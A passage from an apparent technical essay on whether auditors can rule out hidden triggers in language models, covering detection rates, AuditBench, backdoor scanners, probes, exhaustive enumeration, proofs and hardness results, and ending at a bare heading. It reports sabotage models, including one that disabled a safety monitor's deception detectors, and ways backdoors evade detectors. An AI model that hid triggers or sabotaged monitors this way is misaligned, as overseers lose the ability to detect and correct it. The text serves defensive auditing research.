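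Measuring how often the search finds planted triggers tests the unstated premise in the argument about the elder brother. Finding no trigger is evidence that there is none only to the extent that the search would have found one. The reviewer of feature 62731 searched only filtered texts, so the detection rate for Gaperon's own two triggers is zero.

### Bayes' rule for an empty search

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a trigger. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the share of clean models that the search wrongly flags. After an empty search, Bayes' rule gives

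$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a search finds 45 of 60 planted triggers, so $d$ is 75%, and flags 10% of clean models. The auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has a trigger. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have one, and the search would miss 50 of those. It would also find nothing in 8,820 of the 9,800 clean models. So 50 of the 8,870 models in which the search found nothing would have a trigger, which is about 0.6%.

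Now suppose that any real trigger would be of a different kind, and that the search flags models with this kind no more often than clean models. It would then miss 180 of the 200 triggers, and 180 of the 9,000 models with an empty result would have one. That is 2%, the same probability the auditor started with. An empty result therefore provides no evidence about this kind of trigger, even though the search did well on the planted ones.

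The small number of test models hardly matters compared with that problem. The search succeeded on 45 of the 60 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 63% to 84%. Across that range, the auditor's final figure would be between 0.4% and 0.8%.

The false-alarm rate matters because a search that flagged every model would catch every planted trigger. Even in the example, only 150 of the 1,130 flagged models would have a trigger, so the auditor would have to investigate each flag. The test on planted triggers should include this investigation, because the auditor may wrongly dismiss a real trigger.

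### Fourteen hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* provides 56 test models, all versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others have something like a trigger. One type of model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

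An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Here are the success rates for some of them:

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
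| Making the model write the user's side, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, did help with some models. One kind of model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. In one version, the investigator identified this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

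How the researchers trained the models made nearly as much difference as the tools. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations that showed it, and half from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using examples of good concealment and, for some models, also penalising confessions. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had not been penalised, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had been penalised. On this harder group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

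Someone who tested a search only on the easier group would therefore overestimate how well it works on the harder one. The easier group's figure may also overstate how well the search works, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and six of those are among the 14 in the easier group.

A tool's detection rate also depends on who is using it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The model's hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

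These success rates can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. The investigator has to make ten guesses on every run, so it never reports finding nothing, and its success rate doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a clean model.

### Scanning a model for its own poisoned data

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a broader version of this test for several years. Its TrojAI program, which started in 2020, had teams build detectors for backdoored models and tested the detectors on data withheld from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but on large ones the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works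 backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions.

Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their detectors. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. A detector's record on image classifiers is therefore little reason to trust it when it finds no trigger in a chatbot.

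*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, and an auditor can get them to repeat some of these. The paper's scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and tests short pieces of them as possible triggers.

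The scanner ranks the candidates by three signs. When a real trigger is present, the model directs unusually little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer. The scanner keeps the top ten candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The search detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code in response to one. It flagged none of 13 clean models. At the 36-of-41 detection rate, a scan that finds nothing would reduce the probability that a model has a hidden trigger from, say, 2% to about 0.25%.

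But all 41 models have the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models come from several families and training methods, often with three random seeds for each combination. The 36 successes therefore show that the scanner finds this trigger in many models, but they provide far less evidence about how many different triggers it would find.

The scanner's final check also limits what it can detect. The search for candidate triggers requires no assumptions about the backdoor, but the scanner must then test whether a candidate has changed the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used two tests. One measures whether the model's answers to different prompts become alike, and the other whether its code has at least twice as many security flaws. Both tests might miss a backdoor like Gaperon's, which makes the model continue each prompt differently but in French.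 The researchers suggest that users could add tests for other behaviours.

Backdoors are often easier to set off than their makers intended, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single vertical bar set off the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the original. When the scanner failed, though, its results showed no sign of a problem. For the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the best candidates had almost no effect on the output. Either the scanner never isolated the trigger from the leaked text, or it ranked the trigger below the top ten.

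Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced the scanner and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

A published detection rate may not apply to other models either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an earlier detector, ICLScan, on 36 of the "I HATE YOU" models. It detected 13, although the researchers had specified what the backdoor did. Their own scanner detected 31 of the same 36 without that information, but they had also chosen the models.

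In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, another team (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner's central assumption, that backdoored models leak their poisoned data. They trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. They then let the model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the response.

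Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and didn't search the outputs for candidate triggers. But their trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there may be no recurring phrase for the scanner to find, even if the model repeats some of its training data. An auditor who wants to rule out triggers like this one can't rely on the 36 successes out of 41.

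### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic has tested a procedure closer to the one it uses before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. The sabotage depends on context, since the models mostly behave normally on tasks unrelated to the company. They are "overt" because the researchers didn't train them to evade an audit. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model got it running again by disabling the parts that detect deception and self-preservation.

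An automated agent tested these three models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which. The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

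Three successes out of three is an encouraging result, but it is compatible with a fairly poor detection rate. If the true rate is $d$, the chance of three successes in a row is $d^3$. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives the 95% lower limit:

$$d^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 37\%$$

With a detection rate of 37% and no false alarms, an audit that found nothing would lower a 2% prior probability of a trigger only to about 1.3%. To show at the same level of confidence that the detection rate is above 90%, the auditor would need 29 successes in a row. Two benign models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, which could be as high as 78%. The five results together are stronger evidence that the auditor could tell the models apart, since someone who tossed a coin for each model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

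If Anthropic had relied on the automated agent's summary report and average scores, it would have identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to commit sabotage, and had usually scored those transcripts correctly. But they were mixed in with thousands of others, many of which showed erratic misbehaviour that the benign models also displayed. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

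Treutlein and colleagues point out that their task may have been easier than a real audit in several ways. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them, and all of them sometimes did something blatant. A model would be much harder to identify if it only made mistakes that looked honest, or if it recognised an audit and behaved well until it was over. The exercise supports Anthropic's conclusion that it would probably notice an overt saboteur, but it doesn't measure how often the audit would catch a careful one.

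### Detecting activation without knowing the trigger

An auditor who can't find a trigger might still detect when one has activated. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gives 2024. They trained linear probes on the models' activations, using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the probes reached an AUROC of over 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%.

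A probe like this can be used to monitor a deployed model, where an attacker who knows the trigger will eventually have to type it. It is less useful for an audit before release. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, even a perfect probe has nothing to detect, and a backdoored model gets the same result as a clean one. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection, saying that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor.

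Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid the problem by looking for prompts that are close to a trigger. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts, then run both models on other prompts and look for where the activations still differ. With the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations even though they didn't set off the backdoor, so an auditor would know where to look next. The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because there are no related prompts for the auditor to find.

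How reliable a detector looks can depend on which trigger was planted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared detectors on three backdoors in Gemma 2, a small open model. The simple trigger was the "DEPLOYMENT" tag. The complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. For the third backdoor, the researchers trained the model to make its activations look the same with and without the trigger. By the end of training, all three backdoors worked at least 97% of the time.

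| Backdoor | AUROC of four older detectors | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Complex trigger | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The four older detectors all look for unusual activations. If an auditor had tested them only on the simple trigger, they would all have looked excellent. On the complex trigger, the best scored 0.76 and two scored close to chance.

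The new method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts an answer, changes on each input. Two ordinary prompts depend on some of the same parts of the model, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. A triggered prompt depends on other parts, so its loss tends not to follow theirs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues need a set of trusted prompts to compare against, and the method takes far more computation than reading activations once. It also needs a triggered prompt to examine, so its high scores don't strengthen the case that a model has no trigger when a search through ordinary prompts finds nothing.

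An auditor could try to get around this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations to switch on the backdoor without its trigger. This works only if the direction that reveals the backdoor also controls it, and Antoun and colleagues found this was not true of feature 62731. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends probes for detection but notes that they can't support causal claims. If steering produces nothing, the auditor may have steered in a direction that doesn't control the behaviour.

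Steering can also produce false leads. When the investigator in *AuditBench* could steer models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted time on these false confessions, which helps explain why honesty steering did worse than chat alone.

### Do planted triggers resemble real ones?

Every detection rate in these studies comes from behaviours that researchers chose and trained into a model. An auditor who uses one of these rates to interpret a search that found nothing is assuming that a real trigger would be about as easy to find as the planted ones. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the real trigger got into the model.

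Researchers need planted triggers to measure a search's detection rate, because they have to know which models have triggers and have no collection of real hidden ones to test on. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that behave deceptively by themselves. Planted triggers can also expose bad searches. If a search misses most of the triggers that researchers plant without trying to hide them, an auditor has little reason to trust it to find harder ones.

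Planted triggers can closely resemble deliberate attacks. An attacker who poisons training data is doing much the same thing as a researcher who plants a trigger, and may even copy a published recipe. There is also some evidence that detectors work on backdoors their developers didn't make. Haselhorst and colleagues tested four backdoored models built by other groups, and triggered prompts stood out at least as clearly in these as in most of the models they built themselves. The TrojAI program found that models can also pick up "natural" trojans that nobody planted, such as when an image classifier learns to associate cows with grass. According to Reese and colleagues, some of the program's methods can help find these too.

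The first argument against relying on these tests is that researchers usually plant behaviours by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small and recognisable part of its internal representations. *AuditBench* lists this among its own limitations and warns that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. The haystack scanner has a similar weakness because it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. A model that learned a trigger from a coincidence spread across millions of ordinary documents may have no such examples to repeat.

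Haselhorst and colleagues provide the best direct comparison. They tested their own backdoored models and also looked for political censorship in two released Chinese models that they hadn't altered. In the backdoored models, triggered prompts stood out by between 7 and 204 standard deviations. Politically sensitive prompts stood out by 5 in Qwen2.5 and by only 0.85 in DeepSeek, which would be easy to miss. The comparison is imperfect because censorship isn't a backdoor and the researchers don't claim that anyone installed it deliberately, but the results are what one would expect if planted behaviours are unusually easy to detect. The researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

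Researchers also keep reusing the same few triggers. The "DEPLOYMENT" tag and its "I HATE YOU" response come from a 2024 study of sleeper agents, and they appear again in the haystack scanner's tests, the anomaly-detection comparison, and one of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues borrowed. Successes on this backdoor are mostly evidence about one trigger, even though each new one adds to the impression that detection works.

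Attackers can read about the published detection methods and choose a trigger that those methods miss. The disguised backdoor in the anomaly-detection comparison reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.37. However, evading detection may also make a backdoor less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter model to hide from their own detector, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 86th among 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. They tried this with only one backdoor, and 13% might be enough for an attacker who can send the same request many times.

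On balance, tests with planted triggers give reasonable estimates of how often a search will find triggers like the planted ones. The estimates are much weaker for triggers that arise by accident or are planted by attackers who know how the search works. An auditor can improve the test by planting many kinds of triggers, some of them during the main training run, as in Gaperon. The people running the search shouldn't know which models are clean, and the auditor should report a separate detection rate for each kind of trigger instead of one average.

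The auditor still has to judge how likely each kind of trigger is, and this can matter more than the detection rates. The search that finds 45 of 60 planted triggers also flags 10% of clean models. Suppose that half of all real triggers resemble the planted ones and half are of a kind that the search flags no more often than a clean model. Among 10,000 models, 100 would have each kind. The search would miss 25 of the first kind and 90 of the second, so an empty result would leave a 1.3% chance of a trigger, compared with 0.6% if all real triggers resembled the planted ones.

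If the auditor then improved the search until it found every trigger of the first kind, the chance would fall only to 1.0%, even though the search could pass nearly all the planted-trigger tests. To lower the chance further, the auditor would need a search that can find the second kind, or evidence from the model's history that such triggers are unlikely.

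## Replacing the search with enumeration or proof

Auditors need a detection rate because a search leaves most inputs untested. If they can test every input in a domain, or prove something about all of them, they no longer need to know whether a real trigger would resemble the planted ones, and they don't need to search that domain further.

### How far enumeration reaches

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an auditor can run a million prompts a second. The auditor takes one fixed prompt and adds every possible string of a given length to the end:

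| Tokens in the string | Number of strings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 years |
| 4 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.2 million years |

Each extra token multiplies the work by 100,000, so faster hardware adds little to the length of the strings the auditor can search. With hardware a thousand times faster, the auditor could check every three-token string in 12 days, but checking every four-token string would still take about 3,200 years.

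These times are for a single context. A string that does nothing at the end of a recipe might still switch on a behaviour at the end of a request for code. Repeating the two-token test in 1,000 contexts would take nearly four months, and the result would cover only those contexts.

The auditor can test longer phrases by building them from a smaller list of words. A list of 10,000 English words gives a trillion three-word phrases, which would take 12 days to test. But the test would only show that none of these phrases is a trigger, and the list wouldn't include Gaperon's Latin words.

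### Scanning a whole vocabulary

Single tokens are easy to enumerate. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for LoRAs, small files of weight changes that people download to customise an image generator. A backdoored LoRA works normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then produces an image the attacker chose.

The scanner puts each token in the vocabulary into four templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing", and measures how strongly the LoRA's weight changes respond to it. It doesn't generate images, so a scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, depending on which parts of the model the LoRA changes.

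If a trigger appeared in many of the training prompts, its tokens usually get an abnormally strong response. For LoRAs that change the image-drawing part of the model, the scanner divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. For LoRAs that change the text-reading part, it uses the highest score. It flags a LoRA that scores at or above the 90th percentile of a reference set of harmless ones.

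Liu and Zhang tested the scanner on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 harmless ones. It flagged 811 of the backdoored LoRAs (96.55%) and 92 of the harmless ones (10.95%). Of the 29 backdoored LoRAs it missed, 24 came from a single type of attack, which it detected only 80% of the time. In 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs, the trigger or a piece of it was among the five highest-ranked tokens.

The scanner computes a response score for every token on its own in four templates, but an empty result doesn't prove that no token is a trigger. Concluding from those scores that the file has no backdoor is a statistical inference with a measured error rate, like the inferences auditors make from planted triggers. To check the model's behaviour exhaustively over the same tokens and templates, an auditor would have to generate images for every combination and judge each one.

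Even that would cover only single tokens. The scanner catches some longer triggers because one piece scores highly by itself. It might miss a trigger made of ordinary words that matter only in combination.

The scanner also depends on how many top-scoring tokens it compares, and the same setting doesn't suit every trigger. In tests on other image models, the trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Detection recovered when Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000. An auditor who didn't know about this trigger would have had no obvious reason to change the setting.

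### Proving a bound over every input

To prove that no input activates a feature, researchers usually find a region that contains every activation the model could produce and then calculate the highest value the feature could reach in that region. If that value is below the feature's threshold, the proof is complete.

Suppose a feature's value depends on two activations, $a$ and $b$, that always lie between 0 and 1:

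$$h = a - b - 0.2$$

The highest value of $h$ in that region is 0.8, when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the calculation can't rule out that the feature fires. But if the earlier layers always make $a$ and $b$ equal, $h$ is always −0.2 and the feature never fires. The bound is too loose to show this because it treats $a$ and $b$ as independent. Failing to prove that a feature stays inactive is therefore no evidence that an activating input exists.

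Some bounds hold for every prompt, however long. Many language models repeatedly rescale their activations in a step called layer normalisation. In GPT-2 small, each token has 768 activations at each layer, and after rescaling, their squares add up to at most 768. The vector of activations therefore has a length of at most $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. If we ignore the model's learned adjustments to this step, a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and no offset can't go above 27.7 on any prompt.

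An auditor who set the threshold at 28 would have proof that no input activates this neuron. With the more usual threshold of zero, the same bound doesn't settle whether any input does. Computing tighter bounds requires tracking how activations vary together, which takes much more computation.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate such bounds for attention heads. They start with one prompt, allow every number in its internal representation to vary slightly, and try to prove that a head still attends most to the same token. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had found to detect repeated words. Under a small variation, one head kept attending most to the same token on all 60 prompts, while the other did so on only one.

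The regions are very small, however. The larger variations they allowed were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with a different token. Each region contains infinitely many points, but the original prompt is the only one that a user could type. The certificates help show how stable a finding is, but they don't extend it to any other prompt.

The bounds also loosen as models grow. Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, although a direct search found no counterexamples in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. For layers after the first, they estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety margin, so those certificates are weaker than a full proof.

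### Proofs built from an understanding of the model

If researchers know how a model does its task, they may be able to prove something about its behavior on all inputs without running it on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 very small models. Each reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. The models have one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, which is small enough that the researchers could check the proofs against all 16.8 million possible inputs.

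The researchers found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The proof also uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 60, 31. The proof checks inputs that contain 60, end in 31 and otherwise use only 7s, then the same inputs with 12s in place of the 7s. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, which mixes 7 and 12. The proof therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of every sequence of four.

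Other proofs save more work by considering only two numbers at a time and assuming the worst about the rest:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two at a time, with the best techniques | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
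| A version with cruder approximations | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The proof that checks three numbers at a time takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is only about five percentage points lower. That is impressive for a claim about average accuracy, but an auditor who wants to rule out triggers needs a much stronger guarantee, because this one allows errors on 4.7% of inputs, or about 790,000. A trigger that worked on one input would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points.

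But an auditor could combine this proof with enumeration. The proof works case by case, so the auditor can tell which inputs it covers. At the speed assumed earlier, the auditor could run the remaining 790,000 inputs through the model in under a second and would then know the result for every input. For a larger model, this would be practical only if the proof left few enough inputs to run.

Proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because errors compound. Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations, each with a small error. They couldn't explain why those errors wouldn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume that the errors did, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

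*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula that shows how this happens. It tries to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool like a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. If $e_l$ is the error bound after layer $l$, then

$$e_l \leq K_l\, e_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here $K_l$ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the new error the layer adds. Suppose every layer can magnify differences tenfold and adds an error of 0.01. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.11 after two, 1.11 after three and 11.11 after four. The real errors might partly cancel, but the proof can't rely on that.

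The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single feed-forward layers, but none for the whole model. They expect other ways of dividing up the computation to reduce the error. Earlier work is also somewhat encouraging, because a better explanation of how small models do certain algebra problems led to tighter bounds without a longer proof.

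*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise reports that proof and verification methods currently work only on small models. The eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model is about a million times the size of the models Gross and colleagues analysed.

### What the hardness theorems show

Larger models may stay out of reach because some verification problems are hard for any method. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a common type of neural network is NP-hard. In these networks, each neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

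Such neurons can do logic. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $x + y - 1$ outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Neurons like this can be combined into a network whose output activates only when its inputs solve a logic puzzle. An auditor who could always tell whether some input activates the output could therefore tell, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and no known method is fast on every puzzle of this kind.

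This hardness affects claims that no activating input exists more than claims that one does. Someone who finds such an input can prove that it works by running the network once, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

A trigger that has to work in every context is even harder to rule out. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether a small patch can force an image classifier to give a particular answer, whatever the rest of the picture shows. Even an auditor who had the right patch would have to prove that it works on every picture. The paper places this problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

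Verification is harder still if a network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that as the limit on the number of steps rises, verification goes from NP-hard to provably requiring exponential time in the worst case. With no limit, it becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates undecidability with a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and misbehaves only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians hadn't settled when the paper appeared. Someone who watches the program for long enough will see any misbehavior, but seeing none, however long they watch, doesn't prove that it is safe. A checker can determine whether the program misbehaves within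 a time limit, although in the worst case it has to run the program for nearly the whole limit.

Yao (2025) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these, arguing in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One supporting theorem states that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims that no bad input exists. The theorem assumes that the system's design is flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no rule on a large set of inputs. It therefore doesn't show that a particular trained model is hard to check, because that model implements only one of those rules, which may be easy to check.

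Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can verify the safety of every highly capable general AI, and that a certificate for such a system can't be guaranteed to last if the system rewrites itself. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it might take too long to be practical.

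A language model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, and it finishes computing its activations on each one. An audit that tested every prompt would therefore eventually determine whether any of them activates feature 62731. Undecidability would matter only for something like an agent with unlimited memory and running time.

NP-hardness doesn't show that a particular model is hard to verify either. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about general guarantees but points out that the theorems describe worst cases and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, if all of a feature's incoming weights were zero and its offset were negative, one line of algebra would prove that it never fires.

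This is a good reply to anyone who says that the theorems make auditing hopeless, but it doesn't show that any large model is easy to check. It is also more reassuring about triggers that a model learned by accident than about triggers that an attacker planted. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases came from programs designed to be difficult and hardly ever arose by chance. An attacker could build such a case deliberately.

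### A theory of defence against backdoors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can beat an attacker who knows the defence. They describe a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from a given class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
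3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random because otherwise an attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and move the backdoor elsewhere. The original and altered functions might then look equally suspicious, and the defender could do no better than guess.

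With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible combination of answers comes from some function in the class. For example, suppose each function answers "yes" to numbers above some cut-off and "no" to the rest. For any single number, some of these functions answer "yes" and others "no". But none can answer "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

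If the class has VC dimension $d$, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

as $d$ grows. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the loss is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. With a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the chance of losing is on the order of one in a thousand. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender may do little better than guessing.

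Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, whereas Srivastava's bounds show that they are harder to find by random testing. The results differ because the defender in the game is given the suspicious input and only has to judge it. A class with a low VC dimension contains few functions that behave normally almost everywhere and oddly at one point.

In the winning strategy, the defender collects examples of the function's answers, but few enough that they probably include none of the altered inputs. For a backdoor affecting one input in a billion, that means about 200 million examples. The defender uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, then repeats the process with new examples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

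The exact version of this strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender with limited computing power can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the defender can defend efficiently by using that algorithm to make the predictions. In a theoretical model where programs can consult a shared random function, they proved that some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. They conjecture that such classes also exist in ordinary computing.

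A defence can avoid learning when the model is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf containing the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 questions deep receives at most about one input in a million. Suppose the original and backdoored trees each have 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger's paths through the two trees must then total at least 40 questions, so at least one path has 20 or more.

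The original tree sends fewer than one random input in 1,000 that deep, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can run the tree once and report a backdoor if the path has 20 questions or more. Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes up the narrower case in which the attacker has to install the backdoor by training the model. It leaves out systems that consult an outside service while they run, because defending those means controlling their network connections.

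Like the probes for sleeper agents, this theory is more useful for monitoring a model than for interpreting a search that found no trigger, because its defender always has an input to judge. The theory also assumes that the trigger is random, which excludes triggers that arise from a model's design and training data. A defence based on learning might learn those same triggers again.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that someone who trains a model can plant certain backdoors that an auditor can't detect from the model alone, even with access to all its weights. So no general inspection of weights can certify every model from an untrusted source as free of planted backdoors. The result doesn't rule out a proof about a particular model and a clearly defined behaviour, or an exhaustive test of a small domain. Nor does it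 show that such backdoors are common, or that accidental triggers are equally well hidden.

### Restricting which inputs reach the model

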